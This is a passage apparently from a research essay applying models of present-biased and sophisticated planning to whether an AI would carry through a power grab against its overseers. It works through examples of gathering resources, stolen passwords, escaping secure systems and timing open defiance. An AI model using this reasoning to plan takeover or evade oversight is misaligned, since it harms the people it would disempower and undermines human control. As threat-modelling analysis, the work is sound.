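Dividing the quitting rule by β makes it easier to apply to a long plan with only one route. The agent goes on at a given step if

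R ≥ (cost of the next step)/β + (cost of all the steps after it).

The agent therefore acts as if the next step takes 1/β times its true effort, and it judges the effort of every later step correctly. If β is 1/2, the next step counts double. The agent reaches the end only if it finds R large enough at every step.

### Late costs and nearby temptations

In all the plans below, β = 1/2 and δ = 1. At each point the agent can take the next step or drop the plan for good, but it cannot pause.

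The simplest plan has n steps that each cost c. The agent starts if

R ≥ c/β + (n − 1)c.

For ten steps of cost 1, this means the agent needs a reward of at least 2 + 9 = 11, while a consistent agent would need 10. After the first step, nine remain and the required reward drops to 10. It keeps falling by 1 with each step, so an agent that starts will finish. A thousand steps of cost 1 would require a reward of 1,001 instead of 1,000, because present bias adds (1/β − 1)c to the required reward however long the plan is.

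A hyperbolic agent behaves in the same way. Under any discount function that falls with delay, an agent partway through a plan of equal steps has fewer steps left to weigh against the reward, and it gives the reward more weight because the reward is closer. If the plan was worth starting, it looks better with each step.

A naive agent may start a plan and then abandon it if the last step is much harder than the rest. Suppose that nine steps cost 1 each, the tenth costs 15, and the reward is 27. The total cost is 24, so a consistent agent would finish. With β = ½, the naive agent values the future reward at 13.5. It starts because it perceives the total cost as 1 + ½(8 + 15) = 12.5. Before the ninth step, the perceived remaining cost is only 8.5. But at the tenth step, the cost of 15 is immediate and counts in full. This exceeds 13.5, so the agent quits, having spent 9 without getting the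 reward. Any β from 0.25 to 0.55 gives the same result.

The outcome of a plan depends on the order in which its costs fall, as the next table shows. Every plan in the table has ten steps, a total cost of 24 and a reward of 27.

| Costs in order | Perceived cost at the start | Highest perceived cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 2.4 | 13.2 | 13.2, at the start | Finishes |
| Nine of 1, then 15 | 12.5 | 15, at the last step | Quits after spending 9 |
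| Five of 1, then 15, then four of 1 | 12.5 | 17, at the sixth step | Quits after spending 5 |
| 15, then nine of 1 | 19.5 | 19.5, at the start | Never starts |

An agent can sometimes rescue a plan by making it longer. If it could split the final step of 15 into two steps of 7.5, the perceived cost before the first of them would be 7.5 + 3.75 = 11.25, and it would finish the plan in eleven steps, though it could not in ten. Whether an AI could do this in a power grab depends on the step. It might copy a large file in pieces, but it could hardly split an act of open defiance against its overseers into smaller ones.

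A nearby temptation can break a plan even when its steps require no sacrifice. Suppose each step adds 1 to what the agent has gathered, which it can spend at any time on something it wants immediately. Spending it ends the plan. If the agent completes 20 steps, it gets 30, but until then it values the 30 at 15. After 15 steps, it is indifferent between spending the 15 it has gathered and continuing. After 16 steps, it spends the 16 and gives up the 30 it would have received four steps later.

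Evans and colleagues simulate a similar failure with an agent called Alice, who wants to eat at a vegetarian café. The shortest way there goes past a doughnut shop. Alice prefers the café when she sets out, but once she is near the doughnuts she values them more than a better meal a little further on, so she goes in.

How much the exit must be worth before the agent takes it depends on the agent's discount weights. With a β of 0.7, the agent would value the 30 at 21 throughout, and it would finish because the exit is never worth more than 19. If each step took a day, a hyperbolic agent with a k of 0.0016 per day, the questionnaire estimate for Claude and Gemini, would value the 30 at more than 29 from the start, so it would also finish. With a k of 1, it would value the 30 at only 30/19, or about 1.6, after two steps, so it would take the exit, which is then worth 2.

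A longer plan gives the agent more chances to meet a demanding step or a good exit. A power grab is especially likely to tempt the agent away from its plan, because the money, access or computing power it gathers along the way is usually useful for other things. But a naive agent can complete a very long plan if no such step or exit comes up.

### Always tomorrow

An agent that can pause can also fail by repeatedly putting off a task. Kleinberg and Oren retell a story by the economist George Akerlof, who needed to post a package. Each day without it inconvenienced the recipient a little, and posting it was a nuisance. For months, Akerlof decided each day to send it the next day.

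Let c be the cost of the job and x the cost of waiting one more period. If the agent acts now, it counts c in full. If it plans to act next period, and the cost of waiting also falls later, it counts β(c + x). It prefers to wait whenever c > β(c + x), which is the same as

x < (1/β − 1)c.

The agent faces the same comparison next period, so it keeps planning to start the job tomorrow and never does. If the waiting cost x falls immediately rather than later, the agent counts it in full and delays when x < (1 − β)c. With β = 1/2 and a job that costs 10, the agent delays if the waiting cost per period is below 10 when it falls later, or below 5 when it falls immediately. With β = 0.9, the agent still delays if the waiting cost is below about 1.1 or 1, respectively.

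If pausing were free, the agent would never start even the plan of ten equal steps, however large the reward. Starting today has a perceived cost of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, compared with 5 for starting tomorrow. The agent would start only if each period of delay cost it more than 1.

In a power grab, much of the disadvantage of waiting may be the risk of losing the opportunity, for example because a newer model replaces the AI. Suppose control is worth 1,000 to a naive agent with β = 1/2, one step remains, and the opportunity has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. If the step has an immediate disutility of 5, acting today is worth 500 − 5 = 495 and acting tomorrow is worth ½ × 0.99 × 995, or about 492.5, so the agent acts. If the disutility is 15, acting today is worth 485 and acting tomorrow about 487.6, so the agent waits, and it will repeat this calculation every day until the opportunity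 is gone.

This kind of delay is weaker protection than it looks. If the agent learns that today is its last chance, it stops comparing acting today with acting tomorrow. It compares the cost of 15 with a perceived reward of 500, and acts. A fall in the cost can have the same effect. Akerlof finally sent his package when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

Procrastination can also keep an agent working on something it should have dropped. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe a student, also called Alice, who can pass a course either by giving one presentation, which takes 3 units of effort, or by doing homework every week, which takes 1 unit a week. Her β is 1/3 and passing is worth 6 to her. Each week, she plans to do the homework now and give the presentation next week, because she perceives this as 1 + 1 = 2 units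 of effort, against 3 for presenting now. The discounted reward is also 2, which is just enough to keep her going. If the course lasts ten weeks, she does all the homework and puts in 10 units of effort for a reward worth 6.

### Begun and never finished

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2008, apply the logic of delay to every stage of a project. Their basic project has two stages. Nothing comes of the first stage alone, but once the second is complete, the project pays v in every later period. A period's delay therefore costs v. When δ is close to 1, a naive agent completes a stage only if the stage costs less than

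βv/(1 − β).

This rearranges the condition for the package. The agent finishes the project only if its most demanding stage is below the limit. If that stage is over the limit, the agent never starts when it comes first, but may start and never finish when it comes last.

O'Donoghue and Rabin mention an extreme case, a project with 1,000 days of work that each cost 8 and one day that costs 16. If β is 0.9 and v is 1, the agent will work only on days that cost at most 9. On an ordinary day it compares 8 for working now with 0.9 × (8 + 1) = 8.1 for waiting until tomorrow, so it works. If the hard day comes last, the agent then compares 16 with 0.9 × (16 + 1) = 15.3, so it waits. It never finishes the project, despite completing 1,000 days of work, because each day it plans to do the last day's work tomorrow.

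The agent only ever decides whether to wait one more day, and it loses just 1 by waiting, so the value of the whole project hardly matters here. The payoff of 1 a day has no end, so with δ close to 1 it is worth far more than the 8,016 in effort that the project takes. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that there is no limit to the effort a naive agent might put into a project it never finishes.

An agent in this position is more worrying for the people it might disempower than one that has quit, because it still has everything it gathered and still intends to take the last step. If the effort required for that step fell from 16 to 8, the agent would take it the same day.

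Naive agents also tend to schedule their work in the way that makes them least likely to finish it. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a person who has 12 hours of unpleasant work to do and can do at most 8 in a day. A naive person plans 4 hours today and 8 tomorrow. If, when the day comes, the person is unwilling to start more than 7 hours of work, they do the first 4 hours and never the other 8. They would have finished if they had planned 6 hours for each day.

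Kleinberg and Oren show an agent drifting into such a schedule. A student has three weeks to do two projects. A week takes her 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two. The reward for finishing the course is 16, and β is 1/2. At first she intends to do one project in the second week and one in the third. When the second week comes, the perceived effort is 4 + 2 = 6 if she does one now and one later, and 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 if she leaves both to the end, so she leaves both. In the third week, doing both would take 9 units of effort for a perceived reward of 8, so she drops the course.

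A power grab might well have its hardest step at the end for another reason. Even a perfectly consistent AI would want to finish its preparations before moving openly against its overseers, because the risk of discovery is greatest when it makes an open move. So the plan with nine easy steps and a hard tenth may be a fairly realistic model of a power grab, although in some cases the hardest step, such as getting out of a secure system, would come early.

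Two extensions of the basic model bear on plans of this kind. In one, the agent searches for a project at a cost, learns how much it would be worth, and then decides whether to develop it or look for a better one. An AI searching for a weakness to exploit would be in much the same position. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which each search costs 20, development costs 95, and the payoff per period is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With δ at 0.9999, a consistent agent searches until it finds a payoff of at least 0.9353 and then develops that project. A naive agent with a present bias of only 1 per cent (β = 0.99) stops searching at a payoff of at least 0.9364, but completes the project only if the payoff is at least 0.9692. Both agents try 15 or 16 projects on average, but the naive one has only a 48 per cent chance of completing the project it chooses.

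In the other extension, the agent must repeat the first stage if it doesn't finish immediately afterwards. An AI might face this if it had to use stolen passwords before they expired. Suppose β = 1/2, v = 2, the first stage costs 1 and the second costs 6. After the first stage, finishing now costs 6. Putting it off means repeating the first stage and finishing two periods later, which has a perceived cost of ½(6 + 1 + 4) = 5.5. So the agent lets its work lapse, starts again, and repeats this cycle forever. Still, the threat of losing its work makes the agent more willing to finish. It would complete a second stage that cost less than 5, whereas without the threat the limit would be 2.

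### How costly delay can become

Delay does the most damage when the job gets harder over time. Kleinberg and Oren construct a case in which waiting takes no effort, but each period of delay multiplies the effort the job requires by a factor μ slightly below 1/β. If β is 1/2 and μ is 1.9, a job that takes 1 unit of effort today seems to take 0.95 units if the agent leaves it until tomorrow. The agent waits, and the same comparison leads it to wait again at every later date. If it has to do the job after ten delays, the job takes 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, units of effort. In general, n delays multiply the effort by μⁿ, so the ratio between the effort a naive agent spends and what it could have spent can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

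Kleinberg and Oren also prove that an exponential ratio can arise only in a graph that contains a large copy of Akerlof's problem. They call this structure a fan. A fan of size k is a chain of k nodes that are each linked directly to one further node, like a series of days on which the agent could either post the package or wait. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014), in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, found the exact limit. If a graph contains no fan of size k, even after someone deletes some of its parts and merges others, a naive agent pays at most

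(1/β)^(k − 2)

times the lowest possible cost. With β at 1/2 and no fan of size 5, that is at most 8 times. With β at 0.9 it is less than 1.4 times. An agent can waste a great deal only if it has many successive chances to put something off.

These ratios assume that the agent must reach the target. If it can quit, rising costs are more likely to end the plan. Suppose that the job in the example above has a reward of 100. On the first day, the agent could have earned the reward at a cost of 1. After seven delays the job costs about 89, and doing it the next day has a perceived cost of about 85. Both are more than the perceived reward of 50, so the agent gives up. In a car-wash example from *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016), the agent keeps putting off the job, and after 50 steps the perceived cost is 2 per cent more than the perceived reward, so it abandons the task. A power grab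 could become harder in the same way if security improved faster than the AI's ability to get round it.

An overseer may not need to know β, though it would help. Kleinberg and Oren prove that as β varies from 0 to 1, naive agents take at most as many different routes through a graph as the graph has arrows. Drawing the graph of a power grab would be the hard part, but an overseer who managed it could then list every route a naive agent might take, even without measuring its present bias.

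### Delay without present bias, and small inconsistencies

An agent can also postpone forever because it is waiting for something better. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop at any step and collect a reward. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent has a moving horizon, as described earlier, that covers only the present step and the next. At the first step it prefers 2/3 next time to 1/2 now, so it moves on. At the second it prefers 3/4 to 2/3, so it moves on again. Because the next reward is always larger, the agent never stops to collect one.

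An exponential agent in the same position plans to stop at the third step and does so. With δ = 0.9, seen from the start, stopping at the first, second, third or fourth step is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 or 0.583, respectively. An AI with a moving horizon might keep gathering power without ever using it, but other people would still have lost that power.

This agent is far from consistent, but Lattimore and Hutter's bound limits how much a nearly consistent agent can lose, judged by its original weights. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the sum of the differences between each step's weights and the next step's, over all future dates, plus the same kind of difference between the first and last sets of weights.

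For a present-biased agent with δ at 1, only one weight changes from each step to the next, because one date becomes immediate and its weight rises from β to 1. Each step therefore adds 1 − β to the sum, and the bound for a plan of n steps is about n(1 − β). With β at 0.999 and 100 steps, the bound is about 0.1, so if the final payoff counts as 1, the agent can lose no more than about a tenth of it through inconsistency. With β at 0.99, the bound is about 1, and the agent could lose the whole payoff.

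Small changes add up in the case where the loss nearly reaches the bound. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, and at each one the agent gives a weight of 0.001 to every later step and none to the present one. Again only one weight changes at a time, here by 0.001. The agent could turn off the road early and collect a reward of almost 1 at nearly every step from then on. But turning off one step later always makes the later rewards slightly better, and the agent gives no weight to the reward it would miss now. It therefore keeps going and ends up with a single reward, losing more than 99 per cent of what it could have had.

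The bound limits the agent's loss but not how often it changes its mind, so a nearly consistent agent might still drop a power grab that was only slightly better, by its original weights, than the alternatives. But if it wanted power far more than any alternative, a small inconsistency over a moderate number of steps would not stop it.

### Endless delay in a simulation

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, observed endless delay in a simulated agent. The agent knew exactly how its environment worked and searched up to ten steps ahead. At every step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required six steps in a row without taking the 4. The researchers gave it a hyperbolic discount function and tried eleven values of the steepness parameter κ, from 1.0 to 3.0.

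The agent reversed its plans at only one of the eleven values, 1.8. At each of 200 steps, it planned to take the 4 immediately and start working towards the 1,000 at the next step. It collected 792 in total, while an agent that always worked towards the large reward collected 33,000. At the other ten values, the agent either always took the 4 or always worked towards the 1,000. Lamont and colleagues found no reversals with exponential discounting at any δ they tried.

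It makes sense that only a limited range of discount functions would produce this behaviour, because the agent has to be patient enough to find the large reward worth pursuing if it starts tomorrow, but too impatient to start today. The specific κ value of 1.8 is less trustworthy. Lamont and colleagues report that the agent was short-sighted below 1.8 and far-sighted above it, but in their formula a larger κ means steeper discounting, which should have the opposite effect. By that formula, with immediate rewards at full weight, the agent should put off the six steps only if κ is above about 8. The simulation demonstrates that a working planning program can procrastinate for ever, but it doesn't establish how steeply an agent must discount to do so.

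### Agents that are partly naive

An agent may know that its preferences will shift but underestimate by how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this partial naivete. Their partly naive agent expects its future β to be higher than its true β.

An agent that partly foresees its own reversals may still waste effort. In the plan with nine steps of cost 1, a last step of cost 15 and a reward of 27, an agent might have a true β of 0.5 but expect a β of 0.6. It starts because it predicts that at the last step it will value the reward at 16.2, which exceeds the cost of 15. When it gets there, it values the reward at only 13.5 and quits, just as a fully naive agent would. It would foresee this and not start only if it expected a β of 0.55 or less.

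Partial naivete can be worse than complete naivete. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that a fully naive agent may put off the first stage of a project for ever, and lose only the project's benefits. A partly naive agent may realise that it would keep putting off the first stage, and so complete it, but then keep putting off the second and waste the effort it spent on the first.

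## The planner who foresees its own reversals

A sophisticated planner is as biased towards the present as a naive planner with the same β, but it correctly predicts its later choices, and this changes which long plans it begins.

### Solving a plan backwards

Strotz described two strategies for such an agent. It can bind its later selves, which the next section covers, or it can plan consistently, which means rejecting every plan it wouldn't carry out and choosing the best of the rest. To know which plans it would carry out, the agent must treat its future selves as separate decision-makers. Strotz compared them to brothers who take charge of a family estate one after another.

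If the plan has a last step, the agent can use a method that the economist Robert Pollak set out in 1968 and that Huang and Zhou (2017) describe in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems*. The agent first works out what its last self will do, since that self has no successor to consider. It then finds the best choice for the self before that, given what the last self will do, and repeats this step back to the present, a procedure game theorists call backward induction. The result is an equilibrium, meaning that no self could do better by its own weights if it changed its choice while the later selves kept theirs.

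Lattimore and Hutter give a small example. At step 1 an agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on. If it goes on, it chooses at step 2 between 3 immediately and 1 immediately followed by 3 at step 3. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values stopping at 8. It values going on at 9 if the second self waits and 5 if it doesn't. The second self won't wait, because it gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1 and so values the immediate 3 at 9 and waiting at 6. The sophisticated agent foresees this and stops at step 1. A naive agent would go on, expecting 9, and end up with 5.

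Backward induction needs a last step, and an AI with no fixed lifetime may not have one. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if rewards in the distant future add almost nothing to the total. They set all rewards after some step t to zero, solve the shortened problem backwards, and repeat this for larger and larger t. Because the agent has only finitely many actions at each step, they can choose a sequence of these solutions that agree on more and more of the early steps. This sequence converges to a complete plan. If some self could gain by departing from that plan, it could also gain in a shortened problem with a late enough cut-off, which is impossible because each shortened solution is an equilibrium.

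### A costly last step stops the plan at the outset

One of the plans the naive planner abandoned had nine steps with a cost of 1 each, a tenth step with a cost of 15, and a reward of 27. With β at 1/2, the planner completed the first nine steps, at a total cost of 9, and then quit.

The sophisticated planner reasons backward from the tenth step, where it would compare a cost of 15 with a perceived reward of 13.5 and quit. The self at the ninth step would therefore bear a cost of 1 and gain nothing, so it would quit too. The same is true of every earlier self, so the agent never begins.

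Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that, for every task graph, a sophisticated agent never starts towards the target and then gives up. Before it acts, it works back from the target, rules out every stage at which it would quit, and plans only through the remaining stages. If no path through them leads from the start to the target, it stays where it is. The proof assumes that the agent knows the whole graph, so an unexpected obstacle could still make it quit.

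A naive AI that gives up at the tenth step still has whatever money and access it gathered in the first nine, while a sophisticated AI, which never starts, has gathered nothing. But overseers might discover the naive AI's abandoned attempt and learn from it. The sophisticated AI gives them no such warning, and it would start as soon as the cost of the last step fell to 13.5.

Sunk-cost bias, a reluctance to waste what one has already spent, can also make the plan go ahead. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, illustrate it with a gym class that takes 10 units of effort and is worth 19. A basic membership costs 1 upfront and 2 on the day of the class, while a deluxe membership costs 4, all upfront. An agent with β at 1/2 counts the effort and fees of the next step double. A naive agent buys the basic membership and never takes the class. A sophisticated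 agent foresees that it wouldn't attend with either membership, so it buys neither.

Now suppose that quitting also feels like losing half of what the agent has spent. With the deluxe membership, the sophisticated agent would value going to the class at 19 − 20 = −1 and quitting at −2, so it would go. It buys the more expensive membership because it foresees that the fear of wasting 4 will get it to the class. The same bias would lead the agent to complete the ten-step power grab. At the last step, it would value finishing at 27 − 30 = −3 and quitting at −4.5, so it would finish, and knowing this it would start. Developers who train an AI to dislike leaving work unfinished might give it a similar bias.

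### The early exit unravels

In the other plan, each step adds 1 to what the agent has gathered, and it can leave at any time and spend the total. If it completes 20 steps, it gets 30. With β = 1/2, the naive agent leaves after 16 steps.

After 19 steps, the sophisticated agent would compare 19 now with a perceived 15, and leave. After 18 steps, it knows that if it continues, it will leave at the next step with 19, so it compares 18 now with a perceived 9.5, and leaves. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the second, where 2 now beats a perceived 1.5. After one step, the agent is indifferent between leaving with 1 and continuing for one more step to leave with 2. So it leaves with 1 or 2, because it foresees that it would never stay long enough to get the 30.

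For an agent that expects to leave after the next step, the rule is to leave now if the amount gathered, g, is at least β(g + 1), which is the same as

g ≥ β/(1 − β).

An agent with a weaker present bias gathers more before it leaves. If β were 0.9 and the final reward were 20, the last self would still leave, because it would value the 20 at 18, but the unravelling would go back only as far as 9.

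Unravelling starts only if the last self would leave. In the plan with a reward of 30, it would leave if β were below 19/30, or about 0.633. With β at 0.64, the last self values the 30 at 19.2 and stays. Every earlier self can rely on this, so the agent completes the plan. With β at 0.63, the last self values the 30 at 18.9 and would leave, so the plan unravels and the agent leaves with 2. A naive agent with the same β would have stayed until it had 19. An overseer might have to know a sophisticated AI's present bias to within a hundredth to predict whether it would take its first small gain or complete the plan.

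### When foresight makes things worse

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares the two kinds of planner using the example of a cinema that shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks. Someone with β at 1/2 values the films at 3, 5, 8 and 13. In one version, the person has a ticket for only one film. In the other, they have to miss one of the four films to write a report.

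| | Consistent planner | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the one film seen | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Value of the one film missed | 3 | 13 | 5 |

The naive person with the ticket plans to wait for the best film but gives in during the third week, when seeing a film worth 8 now beats the best film's discounted value of 6.5. A sophisticated person would foresee this in the second week and take the film worth 5, since the later film worth 8 would then be worth only 4 to them. In the first week they foresee that choice too, so they take the film worth 3. The early-exit plan unravels in the same way.

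Foresight helps with the report. The naive person keeps putting it off and misses the best film. In the second week, the sophisticated person sees that if they wait, they will wait again in the third, so they write the report right away.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when an agent must do something exactly once, a sophisticated agent never does it later than a naive one with the same β. This helps if the agent would otherwise procrastinate and hurts if it would otherwise be tempted to act too early. Even a tiny present bias can cause large losses in some settings. If no single reward or cost can be larger than X, the long-run loss can come close to 2X for naive agents when costs are immediate, and for sophisticated agents when rewards are immediate. In both cases many small losses accumulate, through repeated delays or through the many steps of an unravelling.

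A second opportunity can reverse the effect. In another of their examples, an agent can take two of three rewards, which come one per period and are worth 6, 11 and 21. The naive agent takes the 6, planning to take the 21 later, but then gives in and takes the 11. The sophisticated agent passes up the 6 so that, with two rewards still to take and only two periods left, it will have to take both the 11 and the 21.

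If an AI's tendency to delay is all that protects its overseers, they are less safe when the AI can foresee its own reversals. The naive AI in the last section, one step away from control, valued acting today at 485 and acting tomorrow at about 487.6, so it waited every day until the opportunity was gone. A sophisticated AI would also rather act tomorrow, but it predicts whether it actually will. It values acting in two days at only about 482.7, less than acting today, so if it expects to wait again tomorrow, it acts now. In any case, it delays by no more than a day.

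An AI that foresees its own reversals might even act sooner than a consistent AI would. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person with β = 1/2 who has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, and writing it means missing sport on television worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. A consistent person writes it on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. The sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. Similarly, an AI that expected to keep delaying its final move might make that move before it was ready. It would be more likely to fail, but overseers would have less time to catch it.

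### How much a sophisticated planner can lose

A naive agent can expend exponentially more effort than necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent that has to reach the target never expends more than 1/β times the minimum effort, however large the graph.

Write C*(u) for the lowest possible cost of reaching the target from stage u, and C(u) for what the sophisticated agent will actually pay. Suppose that the bound holds at every later stage. At u, the agent could take the first action of the cheapest route, which costs c and leads to stage v. It would perceive a cost of

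c + βC(v) ≤ c + C*(v) = C*(u).

The perceived cost of the route it chooses can't be higher than this. Present bias multiplies later costs by β and leaves the immediate cost unchanged, so the perceived cost is also at least βC(u). This gives the bound, βC(u) ≤ C*(u). The bound holds at the target, where both costs are zero, and the argument extends it backward to the start.

The job from the last section, whose cost started at 1 and grew by a factor of 1.9 with each delay, shows how much foreseeing one's own reversals can matter. A naive agent with β at 1/2 does the job after ten delays, at a cost of 613. Suppose a sophisticated agent with the same β has to do the job by then. On the second-to-last day it would wait, because doing the job tomorrow at 1.9 times the cost seems only 0.95 times as costly as doing it today. One day earlier, it would foresee that waiting means doing the job two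 days later at 3.61 times the cost. That seems about 1.8 times as costly as acting now, so it would act. The choice keeps alternating between waiting and acting all the way back to the first day, when the agent does the job at a cost of 1.

Foresight doesn't always save effort, though. Suppose one route takes 100 units of effort now and 1 later, but the agent will put off the last part until it takes 1.9. Another route takes nothing now and 201.8 later. With β at 1/2, the naive agent expects the last part of the first route to take 1, so it perceives the first route as taking 100.5 and the second as taking 100.9. It chooses the first and ends up spending 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, perceives the first route as taking 100.95, and chooses the second. It spends almost twice as much effort as the naive agent, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that the ratio can come arbitrarily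 close to 1/β.

The bound on costs has a worrying counterpart for plans that the agent is free to refuse. If a plan has no tempting exits along the way, and the reward at the target is at least 1/β times the cost of the cheapest route, a sophisticated agent will always start and finish. The ten-step plan costs 24 in total, so with β at 1/2 a reward of 48 guarantees that the agent will complete it, whatever the order of the costs. If the hard step comes last, 30 is enough. An AI that valued control at many times the effort and risk of getting it would therefore not be stopped by a hard last step in such a plan, unless its present bias were extreme.

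Below that level, raising the reward can make the agent refuse. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, β is 1/2 and the first action costs 3. The agent can then finish at a cost of 3, or delay at no immediate cost and finish later at a cost of 5.

| Reward | Would the agent pay 5 at the end? | What it does after the first action | Perceived cost at the start | Perceived reward | Starts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
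| 9 | No | Finishes for 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | Puts it off and pays 5 | 5.5 | 5 | No |
| 11 | Yes | Puts it off and pays 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Yes |

With a reward of 9, the agent takes the easier route and doesn't put off the work, because it knows it would quit if it did. With a reward of 10, it would still finish after a delay, so it would put off the work, and the whole plan would take more effort than the first self will accept. Kleinberg and colleagues construct graphs in which the agent switches between accepting and refusing exponentially many times as the reward grows.

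A stronger present bias can make a sophisticated agent behave better. Suppose it can take a route that costs 3 and then 2, or pay 1 and then choose between paying 5 immediately and 49 later. With β at 1/2, it takes the second route and pays 6. With β at 0.1, it foresees that on the second route it would choose to pay 49 later, so it takes the first route and pays 5, as a consistent agent would. This makes a sophisticated agent harder to predict than a naive one. As β varies, naive agents take at most as many different routes as there are arrows in the graph, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit exists for sophisticated agents.

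The comparison reverses when the agent is collecting rewards, and the naive agent can do better than the sophisticated one. Suppose the agent can stop at any point and take a reward that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 with each of ten steps, up to 613. If β is 1/2, a sophisticated agent that expects to stop at the next step prefers to stop now, because it values the next reward at only 0.95 times the current one. It has to stop at the last step and, working backward, would stop at every earlier step too, so it stops at the start and collects 1. The naive agent keeps planning to wait for 613 but stops one step early and collects 323. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least a share β of the best possible total, because it leaves the best remaining route only for something that seems at least as good, and it overvalues the alternative relative to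 that route by a factor of at most 1/β. A sophisticated agent's share can shrink exponentially as the graph grows.

An AI that nearly doubled its resources at every step might therefore accumulate hundreds of times more if it was naive than if it foresaw its own behaviour.

### Misjudging one's own bias

A partly naive agent underestimates its own bias, but an agent can also overestimate it. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the direction of the mistake matters more than its size. An agent that underestimates its bias can incur exponentially more cost than necessary, as a fully naive agent can. An agent that overestimates its bias, believing its β to be a lower value β′, never incurs more than 1/β′ times the lowest possible cost.

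The job whose cost grows by a factor of 1.9 each day shows why. Suppose the agent's true β is 0.5 but it believes its β is 0.55. It predicts that tomorrow's self will act, because waiting another day would then seem to multiply the cost by 0.55 × 1.9, or about 1.05. It therefore waits today. Tomorrow's self, whose β is still 0.5, makes the same prediction about the day after and also waits, so the small error causes endless delay again. If the agent had believed its β was 0.52, it would have predicted the delay correctly. But any underestimate of the bias causes endless delay at some rate of growth.

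An agent that overestimates its bias expects its later selves to do badly, so it leaves them less to do, and they do no worse than it expected. However, it may reject plans it would have finished. If the reward of the ten-step plan were 31, an agent with a β of 0.5 would complete it. But if that agent believed its β was 0.45, it would expect to value the reward at about 14 at the last step, less than the cost of 15, and would never begin.

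The early-exit plan gives the following results for different true and believed values of β.

| True β | Believed β | Leaves with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (fully naive) | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 |

The agent in the last row would have completed the plan if it had expected to follow through. Instead, it wrongly expects to leave after 19 steps, concludes that continuing is not worthwhile, and leaves after three. An AI might make this mistake if it learned about human weakness of will from its training data and assumed it had the same weakness. Learning that it doesn't could make such an AI more dangerous.

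### Plans with no fixed end

A plan with a known last step normally has only one equilibrium, but a plan without one can have several. For example, the sophisticated AI one step from control can act on odd-numbered days and wait on even-numbered ones, or the reverse. Either rule is stable, since each waiting self knows that the next will act, and each acting self knows that the next would wait. A rule that ignored the date wouldn't be stable, because today's self would rather wait if all later selves would act, and would rather act if they would all wait. Huang and Zhou give another case in which no rule based only on the agent's situation is an equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter's proof avoids the problem by letting each choice depend on the full history, including how many steps have passed.

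When several equilibria exist, it isn't obvious which self's preferred equilibrium the agent will follow. Lattimore and Hutter return to their agent that looks only one step beyond the present and can stop to collect 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A naive agent never stops, while a sophisticated one has two equilibria, stopping at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones. Lattimore and Hutter let the first self choose because it moves first, and it chooses even steps so that it can wait for 2/3. But the second self would prefer odd steps, to collect 3/4. If it could choose again, so could the third, and the agent would never stop, like the naive one.

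Lattimore and Hutter call the choice between equilibria "surprisingly understudied" and see it as one more reason to build agents that discount consistently. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that Strotz's problem can't be solved without a stricter standard than equilibrium alone. Huang and Zhou show that for one class of problems the selves needn't disagree. In this class, the agent decides when to stop and collect a reward, and its discount function satisfies

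w(s) × w(t) ≤ w(s + t),

where w is the weight at a given delay. This means that a long wait reduces a reward's weight no more than two shorter waits, discounted separately, would. Hyperbolic discounting and ordinary present bias both meet the condition, while the agent that looks one step ahead doesn't. Huang and Zhou prove that, under some technical conditions, one equilibrium is then better than all the others for every self at every point.

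That equilibrium may be a long plan. Suppose an AI can leave at any time with a payoff of 10, or stay for another step with a 10 per cent chance of winning 30, and can keep trying indefinitely. Let β be 1/2 and δ be close enough to 1 to ignore. If the AI expects its next self to leave, staying for one more step is worth ½(0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10) = 6, so it leaves now. If it expects its later selves to stay until they win, staying is worth about 15, so it stays. Each expectation is self-fulfilling, so both plans are equilibria. Staying until it wins takes ten steps on average and is better for every self, so an AI that chose the best plan it would actually follow, as Strotz recommended, would stay.

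A known deadline would remove this equilibrium. If the AI knew that after 100 steps it would have to leave with whatever it had, the self with one step to go would compare 10 with 6 and leave, and every earlier self would do the same. Announcing in advance when a model will be retired might therefore unravel a long plan, at least for a sophisticated AI with a strong present bias. But a deadline could also lead an AI that was putting off a burdensome last step to take it in time.

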